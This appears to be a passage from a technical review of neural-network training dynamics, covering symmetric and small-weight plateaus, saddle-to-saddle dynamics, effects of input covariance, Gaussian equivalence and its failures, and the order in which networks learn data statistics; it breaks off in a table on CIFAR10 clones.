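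The choice of size variable is also open to dispute. Bi and colleagues object to scaling by width or parameter count because such changes switch between model classes. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), however, uses the hidden size as its size variable, and finds that networks of different sizes grok at epochs ranging from 12 to 134. Unlike either approach, specialization theory enlarges the input dimension and holds the number of hidden units fixed. In the modular-addition study, the number of tokens grows with $p$, but each token enters the network as a 128-dimensional vector at every size. Bi and colleagues expect that the model's fixed capacity will begin to matter at much larger $p$.

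## Whether identical units or small initial weights cause a plateau

A network on a plateau is usually close to a saddle, and there is more than one kind of saddle. On the symmetric plateau of specialization theory, several hidden units share the same weights. A network can also stall because some or all of its units have weights near zero and contribute almost nothing to the output. In both cases, the loss stays flat until the identical units diverge or the small weights grow. The plateau's height cannot distinguish the two causes, because either way the network computes a function that a narrower network could compute.

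### Building saddles out of a smaller network

In 2000, Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari found a way to place a fixed point of a small network (a setting of the weights where the gradient vanishes) inside a larger one. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended the construction to convolutional kernels and attention heads. All these layers add up the contributions of separate units:

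$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{H}v_i\,\phi(x;u_i).$$

For a hidden neuron, $u_i$ holds the input weights and $v_i$ the output weight. For an attention head, $u_i$ holds the key and query weights, which determine where the head attends, and $v_i$ holds the value weights. With a single output, squared loss and error $e(x)=f(x)-y$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}=\langle\phi(x;u_i)\,e(x)\rangle,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i}=v_i\,\langle\nabla_u\phi(x;u_i)\,e(x)\rangle .$$

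Take a network with $H-1$ units at a fixed point, so that all of these gradients are zero, and add one unit in either of two ways:

- **Copy a unit.** Give the new unit the same $u$ as an existing one, and divide the old output weight between them in any proportion. The function does not change, so neither does $e(x)$. Both averages are the same as in the small network, so they are still zero.
- **Add a silent unit.** Set $u=0$ and $v=0$, for an activation with $\phi(x;0)=0$. The first gradient vanishes because the unit's output is zero, and the second because $v$ is zero.

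The larger network is then also at a fixed point, which Zhang and colleagues call an embedded fixed point. The proof uses only the sum over units and the chain rule, so it also applies to kernels and heads, and to any layer of a deep network. An embedded fixed point may be a local minimum of the larger network's loss, but under mild conditions it is a saddle.

Zhang and colleagues add two constructions for special activations. Doubling the input weights of a ReLU unit doubles its output, so the new unit can be a rescaled copy instead of an exact one. In a linear network, the new unit can be any linear combination of the existing units.

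A single unit with an output weight of 2 can match the two-unit student's plateau error. Copying this unit and giving each copy an output weight of 1 produces exactly the symmetric plateau. Adding a silent unit instead gives the same error, even though one unit is active and the other is idle.

### From one saddle to the next

The second ingredient is the invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that training never leaves once it is inside. For example, identical units stay identical, and a silent unit stays silent because both of its gradients are zero. In ReLU networks, units whose weights are proportional to each other stay proportional, and in linear networks any linear dependence among the units persists. Strictly speaking, these results are for gradient flow, the limit of small steps. Each such constraint makes the network behave as if it had one fewer unit. Zhang and colleagues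 call the number of units that remain the effective width.

These manifolds connect the saddles. If the weights are at a saddle of effective width one and a perturbation breaks exactly one constraint, the network moves along a manifold of effective width two. It can settle at the best two-unit solution it finds there, which is a saddle of the full network if the task needs more than two units. Breaking another constraint repeats the process. The loss curve then has a series of plateaus, each at the loss of a slightly wider network than the last. This pattern is known as saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

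This construction does not guarantee that a real run follows such a path. Real weights never lie exactly on a manifold, and the argument that they stay close to one is partly heuristic. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have proved saddle-to-saddle dynamics for a whole training run only in diagonal linear networks, a very simple model.

### The saddles that training visits

Zhang and colleagues trained six kinds of two-layer network from small random weights and looked at the first-layer weights on the plateau between the first and second drops. Each unit had only two of these weights, so they could plot it as a point.

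| Architecture | Hidden units | On the middle plateau | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected or convolutional | 50 | All units on one line through zero | Units spread over two dimensions |
| ReLU, fully connected or convolutional | 50 | All units along one ray, with different lengths | Units along two rays |
| Quadratic network, linear self-attention | 10 | One large unit, the rest near zero | Two large units, the rest near zero |

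(A quadratic network squares each unit's input, and linear self-attention leaves out the softmax that normally turns attention scores into weights.)

None of these runs visited a saddle where the units have equal weights. The linear and ReLU networks came close, because their units shared a direction, but the units differed in size. Only the quadratic and attention models had silent units on the middle plateau. All six runs started near the point where every weight is zero, which is also a saddle, so the opening plateau had the same cause in each.

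This finding limits how far the symmetric plateau generalizes to other networks, but it does not refute the plateau in the soft committee machine, where the units' weight vectors have equal length as well as equal direction. Zhang and colleagues say that their account does not cover tanh networks. Tanh units are nearly linear when their weights are small, so the weights line up early in training, as in a linear network. But tanh units that point the same way with different lengths do not form an invariant manifold, so nothing guides the network to the next saddle. Both points also hold for erf units, which are S-shaped like tanh units.

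### Two sources of separate stages

Zhang and colleagues identify two mechanisms that lead a network to add effective units one at a time instead of all at once. The first applies to units that are linear in their weights, and the second to units that are quadratic in them.

In the linear case, the data make some directions grow faster than others. While the weights are small, the network's output is close to zero and the weights follow

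$$\dot v_i=\Sigma\,u_i,\qquad \dot u_i=\Sigma^{\top}v_i,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the correlation matrix between the targets and the inputs. Along the direction that belongs to the singular value $s_k$ of $\Sigma$, the weights of every unit grow as $e^{s_kt}$. If the weights start at scale $\epsilon$, the fastest direction reaches order one at time $\ln(1/\epsilon)/s_1$, and the next one has by then reached only about

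$$\epsilon\,e^{s_2t}=\epsilon^{\,1-s_2/s_1}.$$

With $s_2/s_1=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, this is $0.0001^{0.5}=0.01$, so one direction is now a hundred times larger than the other, although both started at the same size. The network's output depends on the product of the two layers, so the slower direction contributes only about 0.0001 to it. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the slower direction takes twice as long as the faster one to reach order one, which leaves a clear plateau between the two drops. With a ratio of 0.9 instead, the slower direction would already be at about 0.4, and the two drops would nearly merge.

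In the quadratic case, the random starting values make some units grow faster than others. The simplest version, $\dot v=v^2$, has the solution $v(t)=1/(1/v_0-t)$. If one unit starts at 0.0002 and another at 0.0001, the larger reaches 1 at $t=4999$, when the smaller is still at about 0.0002. Under exponential growth at a common rate, the smaller would have reached 0.5 by the time the larger reached 1. Because the relative growth rate here increases with size, a twofold lead at the start becomes a 5000-fold lead, and a single unit escapes while the rest stay near zero.

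For other activations, Zhang and colleagues propose a rule based on expanding the unit in powers of its weights around zero. If the first nonzero term is linear, directions should separate first. If it is quadratic or higher, units should separate first. Their simulations with a cubic activation agree with the rule, but it remains a conjecture for powers above two.

### How long small weights delay the first drop

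In a network with several layers of small weights, the signal shrinks at each of them, and so does the gradient that would enlarge them. A chain of single weights shows the effect. Let $r$ of the weights start at $\epsilon$, let the others have a product $\kappa$ of order one, and let $\Gamma$ be the correlation between input and target. The gradient of each small weight contains the product of the other $r-1$ small weights, so at first

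$$\dot w=\kappa\,\Gamma\,w^{\,r-1}.$$

With one small layer, $w$ grows at a constant speed. With two, it grows exponentially, and the time it needs to reach a fixed size is proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. With $r \geq 3$ small layers, it initially grows far more slowly, and that time is proportional to $\epsilon^{-(r-2)}$.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the same law holds for deep nonlinear networks with a single output and smooth activations such as tanh or GELU. Here $r$ is the number of layers that start with small weights, which must be the first $r$ layers. Total depth, width and the choice of activation affect only a constant factor. The signal strength is $\Gamma=\|\langle yx\rangle\|$, which can be computed from a dataset, and doubling it halves the length of the plateau.

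The table compares initial scales of 0.1 and 0.01. The last column is calculated from the formula for the chain of single weights, with escape defined as the point when the network's small weights reach 0.3.

| Small layers | Escape time grows as | Ratio of waits, asymptotic law | Ratio of waits, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | 1 | 1.45 |
| 2 | $\log(1/\epsilon)$ | 2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | $1/\epsilon$ | 10 | 14.5 |
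| 4 | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 100 | 112 |

The two columns differ because the law applies to very small $\epsilon$, and 0.1 is not small compared with 0.3. Both columns still show the contrast between one or two small layers and three or more.

To test the law, Rawal and DeWeese determined the unknown constant at one initial scale for each $r$, then predicted the escape times at the others. The predictions closely matched simulations, including some with MNIST and CIFAR-10 images as inputs and class labels as targets, and remained accurate under ordinary minibatch training. With four small layers, the quantity that the law holds constant varied by less than 10% as the initial scale rose from 0.12 to 0.60 of the escape threshold.

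The law also implies that tiny initial weights should not delay the first drop in a soft committee machine's loss, because its output weights are fixed at one and only one layer starts small. This fits Saad and Solla's solution, in which the loss falls quickly before the symmetric plateau. A loss that stays near its initial value before dropping therefore suggests small weights in two or more layers, or a target with little linear signal, rather than the textbook symmetric plateau.

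Skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, also shorten the plateau. In simulations of four-layer linear and ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues found that networks with longer skips learned faster, because the bypassed layers could stay near zero while the others learned. A count of small layers should therefore exclude those the signal can bypass.

When the network escapes the plateau near zero weights, it is still almost linear, so it learns only the linear part of the target. With a single output, that part is one direction in input space, however many features the teacher has. Rawal and DeWeese show that the network's overlaps with all the teacher's features therefore grow together, in proportions that depend only on the teacher and the input covariance. If the teacher has two orthogonal, equally strong features and the inputs have equal variance in all directions, the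 overlaps are equal.

This joint departure is not specialization, because the overlaps remain equal, as they are on the symmetric plateau. The network could therefore plausibly escape from zero and then stall on that plateau. Rawal and DeWeese do not follow training that far and leave open whether the features later separate in stages. With several outputs, the correlation between input and target is a matrix that can have several singular values, so the linear mechanism can produce stages from the start.

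The law holds only when $\Gamma > 0$. This condition fails when the linear parts of two teacher features cancel, or when the target has no linear part, as with $x_1^2$ for Gaussian inputs. Escape then depends on higher-order terms and takes a different amount of time, so a long initial plateau can also come from the target's interaction order.

### Experiments that separate the causes

Four changes to a training run help distinguish a plateau caused by identical units from one caused by small initial weights. The predictions for identical units come from the solved soft committee machine, and those for small weights come from the two small-weight mechanisms.

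| Change | Identical units | Small weights, linear units | Small weights, quadratic units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start all weights ten times smaller | Drop comes later by a fixed amount | Later by a fixed amount with two small layers, about ten times later with three | About ten times later |
| Enlarge the differences between units tenfold, keep their lengths | Drop comes earlier by a fixed amount | Little change | Little change |
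| Add hidden units | Same plateau height | Little change | Shorter plateaus |
| Flatten the data spectrum | Plateau remains | Only the first plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but remain |

The scale of the initial weights is the easiest thing to change, but the results are also the easiest to misread. Zhang and colleagues found that larger random initial weights gradually shortened the plateaus in linear networks and linear self-attention. But the symmetric plateau also depends on the initial scale, since smaller weights usually mean smaller differences between units. Each tenfold reduction in scale lengthens the symmetric plateau by a fixed amount, and two layers with small weights produce the same logarithmic pattern. Only a delay that grows much faster than logarithmically is clear evidence that small weights cause the plateau.

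Shrinking only the first layer is a more informative test. The escape law then predicts no delay in the first drop, but the symmetric plateau should still lengthen. This is an inference from combining the two results, and neither group tested it.

Large initial weights do not rule out a plateau either. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large, low-rank weights with a small random perturbation. The loss immediately fell exponentially, then went through plateaus and further drops, because the weights began near an invariant manifold, though far from any saddle.

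An experimenter can test whether identical units cause a plateau by breaking their symmetry by hand. Starting from a checkpoint on the plateau, the experimenter computes the average weight vector of the units that seem to share a role, multiplies each unit's deviation from this average by ten, rescales each unit to its old length, and continues training. If identical units cause the plateau, the loss should drop sooner than in the unmodified run. If the units instead have tiny random weights, their average is close to zero, so the procedure leaves them almost unchanged and the loss should drop at about the same time as in the unmodified run.

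Adding noise would not show whether identical units or small initial weights cause the plateau, because noise also makes small weights larger. ReLU units that lie along one ray are a difficult case because their deviations from the average include differences in length. Zhang and colleagues never broke an equal-weight symmetry by hand in their runs, so only the solved model supports the prediction.

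**Width.** In linear networks, the data determine how fast all units grow together along each direction, and Zhang and colleagues found that extra units had little effect on the loss curves. In linear self-attention, extra heads shortened the plateaus. When there are more random starting values, the largest are closer together, so the next head starts closer to the leading one. Shorter plateaus in wider networks are therefore a sign that units are growing one by one. If identical units cause the plateau, its height should stay the same as width increases.

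**Data spectrum.** The spectrum is flat when the singular values of the correlation between inputs and targets are equal. Zhang and colleagues used three singular values that followed a power law and varied its exponent. At an exponent of zero, where all three are equal, the linear networks had only the initial plateau and then learned everything in a single drop in the loss. Linear self-attention still had its later plateaus, though they were shorter. The symmetric plateau should also survive a flat spectrum, because the textbook case already has inputs with equal variance in all directions and equally strong teacher units.

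Zhang and colleagues trained linear and ReLU networks with 1000 hidden units to tell apart images of two handwritten digits. The second plateau was longer for 3 and 5, which look alike, than for 0 and 1. In the linear network, the singular value that controls this plateau was 1.38 for the first pair and 3.90 for the second. Each drop in the loss coincided with the growth of one singular value of the first-layer weights, which raised their rank by one. Together, these results are good evidence that the data determined how long the plateau lasted. The solved model also predicts a rise in rank when the symmetric plateau ends, but the length of that plateau depends on how different the units were at the start.

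## What structured inputs do to the plateau

The solved soft committee machine goes through a symmetric plateau, yet people who train networks seldom report one. Yoshida and Okada (2019), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, attribute this difference to the inputs. They trained a small ReLU network on Iris, a dataset with four measurements per flower, and a larger one on MNIST, 100 times each. Plateaus appeared on Iris but not on MNIST. Because the two networks differed, they also trained a two-unit student on labels from a teacher, with inputs from Iris, MNIST or Gaussian noise. The loss curves still differed greatly, even though the Iris and MNIST runs used the same architecture and learning rate.

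### Inputs with any covariance

Suppose the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the activations are still Gaussian. The overlaps that fix the error are then $Q_{ij}=J_i^\top\Sigma J_j$, $R_{in}=J_i^\top\Sigma B_n$ and $T_{nm}=B_n^\top\Sigma B_m$, and the error formula stays the same. The dynamics change, though. A training step moves $J_i$ by $(\eta/N)\,\delta_i\,\xi$, so $R_{in}$ changes by $(\eta/N)\,\delta_i\,(\xi^\top\Sigma B_n)$. The factor in brackets is not one of the activations. It is a new Gaussian variable, and its covariance with $x_j$ is $J_j^\top\Sigma^2B_n$. The equation for an overlap weighted by $\Sigma$ therefore needs the overlap weighted by $\Sigma^2$, whose equation needs $\Sigma^3$, and so on. Yoshida and Okada track them all:

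$$Q^{(e)}_{ij}=J_i^\top\Sigma^eJ_j,\qquad R^{(e)}_{in}=J_i^\top\Sigma^eB_n,\qquad T^{(e)}_{nm}=B_n^\top\Sigma^eB_m .$$

The chain ends because a covariance matrix with $d$ distinct eigenvalues satisfies a polynomial equation of degree $d$, so $\Sigma^d$ is a linear combination of lower powers. The equations therefore close with $d$ versions of each overlap and depend on the data only through the eigenvalues.

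If every eigenvalue of the input covariance $\Sigma$ is 1, all versions of an overlap ($R^{(0)}$, $R^{(1)}$, and so on) are equal, and the equations reduce to Saad and Solla's. If half the eigenvalues are 0.3 and half are 1.7, the mean is still 1, but $\Sigma^2=2\Sigma-0.51\,I$, so $R^{(2)}=2R^{(1)}-0.51R^{(0)}$. Each overlap then requires two numbers, which together determine how much of it lies in the high-variance half of input space and how much in the low-variance half.

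For two erf units, a small learning rate and teacher vectors of length one in random directions, expanding the equations around the saddle gives the escape in closed form. Write $\mu_1$ for the mean eigenvalue and $\mu_2$ for the mean squared eigenvalue. The plateau's height depends only on $\mu_1$, and the difference between a unit's overlaps with the two teacher vectors grows as $e^{\eta t/\tau}$ with

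$$\tau=\frac{\pi}{2\mu_1\mu_2}\,\sqrt{2(2+\mu_1)}\;\Big(1+\tfrac32\mu_1\Big)^{3/2}.$$

The eigenvalue is squared because higher variance along a direction increases both the gradient along it and how much a given weight change in that direction affects the activations.

| Spectrum | Plateau error | Share of the error at zero output | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eigenvalues 0.112 | 0.00008 | 0.13% | 2900 |
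| All eigenvalues 1 | 0.0116 | 3.5% | 15.2 |
| Half 0.3, half 1.7 | 0.0116 | 3.5% | 10.2 |
| All eigenvalues 15.9 | 0.156 | 20% | 0.29 |

The spread spectrum shortens the escape by a third. This agrees with Yoshida and Okada's numerical solutions of the full equations, in which the plateau became shorter as the two eigenvalues moved apart with the mean held at one.

The first and last rows use the mean eigenvalues that Yoshida and Okada report for MNIST (about 0.112) and Iris (about 15.9). Their numerical solutions also show a longer and lower plateau at smaller input scales. In those solutions, the plateau's length grew faster than $1/\mu_1$, the factor by which a purely linear network would slow down. By the formula, it grows roughly as $1/\mu_1^3$ once the inputs are small. The Iris row is only a rough illustration, because the theory assumes infinitely many input dimensions and Iris has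 four.

The table also shows that the final drop is not always as small compared with the starting error as the earlier remark suggested. Large inputs saturate erf units, and the plateau's share of the starting error rises, though for two units it never exceeds a third.

Yoshida and Okada leave open whether training on MNIST has no plateau or has one that went unseen. A plateau at a thousandth of the starting error would be invisible on a linear axis, and a run could easily end before the plateau did. The spread of the eigenvalues would shorten such a plateau, because it divides $\tau$ by $\mu_2/\mu_1^2$. If MNIST's variance were concentrated in the equivalent of 30 directions out of 784, that ratio would be 26 and $\tau$ would fall from 2900 to about 110.

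Natural data often have eigenvalues that decay as a power law. Worschech and Rosenow (2024) extended the equations to that case in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*. They used $L$ distinct eigenvalues proportional to $l^{-(1+\beta)}$, which requires $(KM+K^2)L$ coupled equations. With two student units, two teacher units, $\beta=1$ and 1024 inputs, the plateau shortened as $L$ grew and finally disappeared. The formula for $\tau$ makes this plausible because, at $\beta=1$ and a mean eigenvalue of one, $\mu_2$ is about 4.5 for ten distinct eigenvalues and about 40 for a hundred.

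The shorter plateau is followed by slower convergence. As $L$ increased, the final approach to zero error slowed from exponential to a power law, because the student learns low-variance directions very slowly. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off in phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a direction from squared projections onto it. With a power-law spectrum, the learner quickly escaped its initial low alignment but then took a long time to learn the low-variance directions in the tail of the spectrum.

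In Worschech and Rosenow's model, the student units still specialize. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence against specialization when the data have a broad spectrum, and only measuring the overlaps can show whether the units have specialized.

### The hidden manifold model

Images do not follow a Gaussian distribution, whatever its covariance. They also occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values. MNIST images have 784 pixel values but an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 14, and CIFAR10 images have 3072 pixel values but an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 35. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* introduced the hidden manifold model, which builds both properties into a teacher-student problem.

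To generate one input, draw $D$ independent Gaussian latent variables $c_1,\dots,c_D$, mix them with a fixed feature matrix $F$, and pass each result through a nonlinear function $f$:

$$u_i=\frac1{\sqrt D}\sum_{r=1}^{D}c_rF_{ir},\qquad x_i=f(u_i),\qquad i=1,\dots,N.$$

The teacher computes the label from the latent variables $c$, while the student sees only $x$. If $f$ is the sign function, each entry of $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so its distribution is far from Gaussian.

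The overlaps still work because the theory requires only the activations to be Gaussian, not the inputs. A student activation is $\lambda=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_iw_if(u_i)$, a sum of $N$ weakly dependent terms, since two different $u_i$ have a correlation of order $1/\sqrt D$. By a version of the central limit theorem, the student's and teacher's activations become jointly Gaussian, a result called Gaussian equivalence. The function $f$ then affects the activations only through $a=\langle f\rangle$, $b=\langle uf\rangle$ and $c=\langle f^2\rangle$, where the averages are over a standard Gaussian $u$. Each input affects the activations as if it were $a+b\,u_i$ plus independent noise of variance $c-a^2-b^2$. For the sign function, 64% of an input's variance is linear signal from the latent variables and 36% acts as noise.

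A student vector has $N$ components and a teacher vector has $D$, so their overlap can no longer be an inner product. It becomes the covariance of their activations, which the inner product already measured for unstructured inputs.

Like the original theory, the equivalence needs few hidden units and a fresh example at every step. It also has two requirements of its own:

- $N$ and $D$ are both large, with a fixed ratio.
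- The weights are balanced, which means that no student vector lines up too closely with a column of $F$, nor with products of several columns. Otherwise a few latent variables dominate the sum and the central limit theorem no longer applies.

With 10,000 inputs, 100 latent variables and two units in each network, the resulting equations closely matched a single training run, in which the student units specialized after about ten examples per input. So the symmetric plateau does not depend on Gaussian inputs. But the derivation assumes a large $D$, and the estimated dimension of MNIST is only 14. In simulations with 25 to 200 latent variables, the final error approached the theoretical value only as $D$ increased.

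### Students of different width on images

The same paper uses the width test described earlier to provide the best-known evidence for a symmetric plateau on real data. On the teacher task, students with different numbers of sigmoidal units learned from a ten-unit teacher with 25 latent variables. Their errors fell together until they all matched the error of the student with a single hidden unit. After roughly a thousand epochs, the wider students' errors fell further, and the widest student reached the lowest error.

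The image tasks were binary: odd against even digits on MNIST, and arbitrary splits of the ten classes into two groups of five on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10. The curves had the same shape on all three. On CIFAR10 the networks overfit, and the test error began to rise again after several epochs. ReLU students also moved from simpler to more complex functions, but some runs were stuck for a long time at poor solutions. The runs varied so much that the paper shows them individually instead of averaging them.

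This seems to contradict Yoshida and Okada, who saw no plateau on MNIST. However, their networks differed in having ReLU units and ten outputs, and they cite earlier work in which multiple outputs made the plateau milder. Comparing networks of different widths can also reveal a shared stage that is too short or too sloped to look flat in a single loss curve.

The image curves show that a wide network spends part of its training doing no better than a single unit, but they do not establish that specialization is the reason. Both layers started with weights of standard deviation 0.001, and a network whose two layers both start with small weights can also learn its units one at a time, as the saddle-to-saddle account predicts. A single sigmoidal unit is also close to a linear classifier, so the descent shared by the two networks might reflect which statistics of the images a network uses first.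 The overlaps can show that the units were interchangeable on the teacher task, but the image task has no teacher, so the only evidence there is the loss curves.

### Where Gaussian equivalence fails

The balance condition suggests that activations may become less Gaussian during training. A unit with random weights averages over many inputs, so its activation is close to Gaussian on almost any dataset. Training then turns the unit towards directions that matter for the task, and the data are often least Gaussian in those directions.

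If inputs come from two clusters centred at $+m$ and $-m$, with $\|m\|=2$ and unit variance around each centre, a unit with weight vector $m/\|m\|$ has an activation with variance 5 and two peaks. A Gaussian with the same variance puts 18% of inputs within 0.5 of zero, but the true share is 6%. Any prediction that uses this Gaussian approximation and depends on how many inputs lie near a decision boundary will be badly off.

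*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) derives the output distribution of linear models trained with a convex loss on a fixed dataset. On a fresh input $x$, the output behaves like $\mu_*^\top x+\alpha_*z$, where $\mu_*$ is the average of the trained weights over training sets and $z$ is Gaussian noise. The output is therefore Gaussian exactly when the projection $\mu_*^\top x$ is. On MNIST the projection was not Gaussian, and a Gaussian with matching mean and variance mispredicted the test performance. The derivation rests partly on a conjecture, which the simulations support.

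They also found an exception for linear teachers trained with squared-error loss, where the test error depends on the inputs only through their mean and covariance, even if the outputs are far from Gaussian. In one experiment with two-peaked inputs, the Gaussian prediction was correct for the squared loss and failed once they mixed in some absolute-error loss. The exception does not cover soft committee machines. Their error averages a nonlinear function of each activation, so the shape of the distribution matters even under squared loss.

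Gaussian equivalence can fail even when the inputs are Gaussian. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied random-feature models, which have a fixed random first layer and a trained linear readout, on Gaussian inputs with equal variance in all $d$ directions. Earlier work had proved the equivalence when the numbers of features and examples are proportional to $d$. Wen and colleagues found that when both grow as $d^2$, the equivalence fails for targets that depend on only a few directions if either the training loss or the test loss is not quadratic.

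Their simplest example is ridge regression on all quadratic polynomials of the input. If the target is the square of one projection of the input, the fitted function contains a multiple of that square, and its output keeps a skewed, chi-squared part however large $d$ becomes. If the target spreads over many quadratic terms, the output is close to Gaussian. In their experiments, the Gaussian surrogate predicted the same error for a target of each kind, but the true errors differed.

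A fully Gaussian approximation of the inputs can fail when the teacher has only a few hidden units. Wen and colleagues propose a small change, which is to keep the few signal directions non-Gaussian and replace everything else with Gaussian variables. They proved that this conditional model gives the correct training and test errors for a large class of targets. A corrected theory of the plateau would need to extend this model to a two-layer student that trains its first layer, which nobody has yet done.

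### What to compute from a dataset

The most useful quantities come from the eigenvalues of the input covariance, computed on the inputs as the network receives them, after any rescaling and with the mean subtracted. From $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the formula for $\tau$ gives the escape time, and for two erf units the plateau error is

$$\epsilon_g^*=\frac1\pi\Big\{2\arcsin\frac{\mu_1}{1+\mu_1}-4\arcsin\frac{\mu_1}{2(1+\mu_1)}\Big\}.$$

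If this lies below the noise in the measured loss, the plateau should not be visible. The numbers will be wrong for other networks, but the effects should go in the same direction. Larger inputs should raise and shorten the plateau, and a wider spread at the same mean should shorten it further.

The ratio $N\mu_1^2/\mu_2$ measures the effective number of input directions. It equals $N$ for a flat spectrum and falls towards one as a single direction accounts for more of the variance. When there are only a few effective directions, the infinite-size equations are unreliable.

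The eigenvalues are enough to predict the plateau's length only if the target's directions are random relative to the data. For a specific teacher, $T^{(2)}=B^\top\Sigma^2B$ replaces $\mu_2$, so labels that depend on low-variance directions should produce a longer plateau than the eigenvalues alone would predict. The weights of a linear fit to the labels roughly show which directions the target depends on.

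Projections onto random directions look Gaussian for nearly any dataset, so a check for Gaussian activations should look at directions a trained unit might use, such as the difference between two class means, the leading principal components, or the weight vector of a trained one-unit network. A kurtosis (fourth moment divided by squared variance) far from the Gaussian value of 3 suggests the activations are not Gaussian. In the two-cluster example it is 1.7.

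Whitening, which rescales the inputs until all covariance eigenvalues are equal, offers a way to test the theory. With $\mu_1$ held fixed, it minimizes $\mu_2$, so a symmetric plateau hidden by a broad spectrum should become longer and easier to see.

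## Which statistics of the data a network learns first

Gaussian equivalence fails when a trained unit turns towards a direction in which the data are not Gaussian. This may matter little at the start of training if networks first use only the means and covariances of their inputs. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) conjecture that a classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent tells the classes apart using statistics of increasingly high order as training proceeds, a tendency they call the distributional simplicity bias. If so, a Gaussian theory could describe the first part of a run correctly and fail later.

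### Cumulants

The order of a statistic is the number of input components it multiplies together. A mean has order one and a covariance order two. Averages of longer products, such as $\langle x_ix_jx_kx_l\rangle$, partly repeat what the lower orders already determine. For example, a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ always has a fourth moment of $3\sigma^4$. Cumulants remove this repetition. They are the coefficients in the expansion

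$$\log\langle e^{s\cdot x}\rangle=\sum_i s_i\kappa_i+\frac1{2!}\sum_{ij}s_is_j\kappa_{ij}+\frac1{3!}\sum_{ijk}s_is_js_k\kappa_{ijk}+\dots$$

The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the covariance. For a single variable with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is $\langle x^4\rangle-3\langle x^2\rangle^2$. Every cumulant of a Gaussian beyond the second is zero, so a Gaussian description leaves out the higher cumulants.

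The conjecture concerns the statistics of each class separately, so "Gaussian" means something weaker here than in the soft committee machine. In the earlier example, the clusters centred at $+m$ and $-m$, with $\|m\|=2$, are each Gaussian, but together they have a fourth cumulant of −32 along the line through their centres. The Saad and Solla equations require activations that are Gaussian over all inputs, so they don't cover even a network that treats each class as a Gaussian.

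### A single neuron, order by order

Refinetti and colleagues demonstrate the bias in a model with one neuron, which outputs $\sigma(\lambda)$ with $\lambda=w\cdot x/\sqrt D$ for a sigmoidal function $\sigma$. The inputs have $D$ components and come from two equally likely classes with labels $y=\pm1$. The first two components are uniform on a rectangle that depends on the class, and the others are Gaussian noise. Training uses the squared error and a fresh example at every step. Expanding $\sigma$ in powers of $\lambda$ turns gradient flow into

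$$\dot w_i\;\propto\;\sum_{k\ge0}\big\langle\lambda^k x_i\,(b_k\,y-c_k)\big\rangle,$$

where $b_k$ and $c_k$ are constants that depend only on $\sigma$. While the weights are small, $\lambda$ is small and the low powers dominate. Higher powers matter as the weights grow, and each power brings in a statistic of higher order:

- **Order zero: the means.** The inputs average to zero over both classes, so only $\langle yx_i\rangle$ remains, which is half the difference $m$ between the class means. The weights grow along $m$.
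- **Order one: the covariance.** The term $\langle\lambda x_i\rangle$ contains the second moment of the inputs. The weights now settle along $W^{-1}m$, where $W$ is the covariance within the classes. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, which gives less weight to directions in which each class spreads widely.
- **Order two: nothing new.** The two classes are mirror images of each other, and the additional terms only repeat the means and covariances.
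- **Order three: the first non-Gaussian part.** The term $\langle\lambda^3x_i\rangle$ contains the fourth moment. Subtracting its Gaussian part leaves the fourth cumulant within the classes, $\kappa^{(4)}$, which adds a correction proportional to $-W^{-1}\kappa^{(4)}[w,w,w]$, with $w$ the discriminant from order one.

To evaluate these formulas for a specific pair of rectangles, let $x_1$ run from −1 to 3 and $x_2$ from 0.1 to 2.1 in one class, and let the other class be its reflection through the origin. Only $x_2$ separates the classes without error, so the best weights point along $x_2$.

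| Order | Statistics used | Weights on $x_1$, $x_2$ | Angle to the best weights | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Class means | 2, 2.2 | 42° | 4.5% |
| One | Means and covariance | 1.5, 6.6 | 13° | 0.45% |
| Three (correction alone) | Fourth cumulant | 5.4, 115 | 3° | 0 |

The correction points in almost exactly the right direction because it depends on the cube of the weights, which magnifies the larger component. Adding enough of it to the discriminant brings the angle below 6°, where the errors disappear. Refinetti and colleagues set the correction's constant by hand, so the calculation alone does not prove that training moves in this direction. Their simulation supports that conclusion. The weights first aligned with the difference between the means, then moved towards the discriminant, and finally reached zero test error.

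Batterman and Woodward (2025) point out in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that this neuron never learns a more complex function. Its decision boundary is always a straight line, and training changes only which statistics determine the line's angle.

### Copies of CIFAR10

The expansion does not carry over easily even to a two-layer network, so Refinetti and colleagues tested larger networks on synthetic copies of CIFAR10, which they call clones. The simplest useful clone is a Gaussian mixture with one Gaussian per class, fitted to that class's mean and covariance. The next clone could not match the third cumulant and set all higher ones to zero, because a distribution has one nonzero cumulant, two, or infinitely many. They therefore used images from generative models. One clone came from ten generative adversarial networks, one per class, and another from a diffusion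 model whose images a pretrained classifier labelled.

They then trained the same network from the same initial weights on either the real images or a clone, and always tested it on real images. For ResNet18, a convolutional network, the two test accuracies were the same at first and then diverged.

| Training images | Statistics that match CIFAR10 | Steps with the same test accuracy as training on real images |
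|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 |
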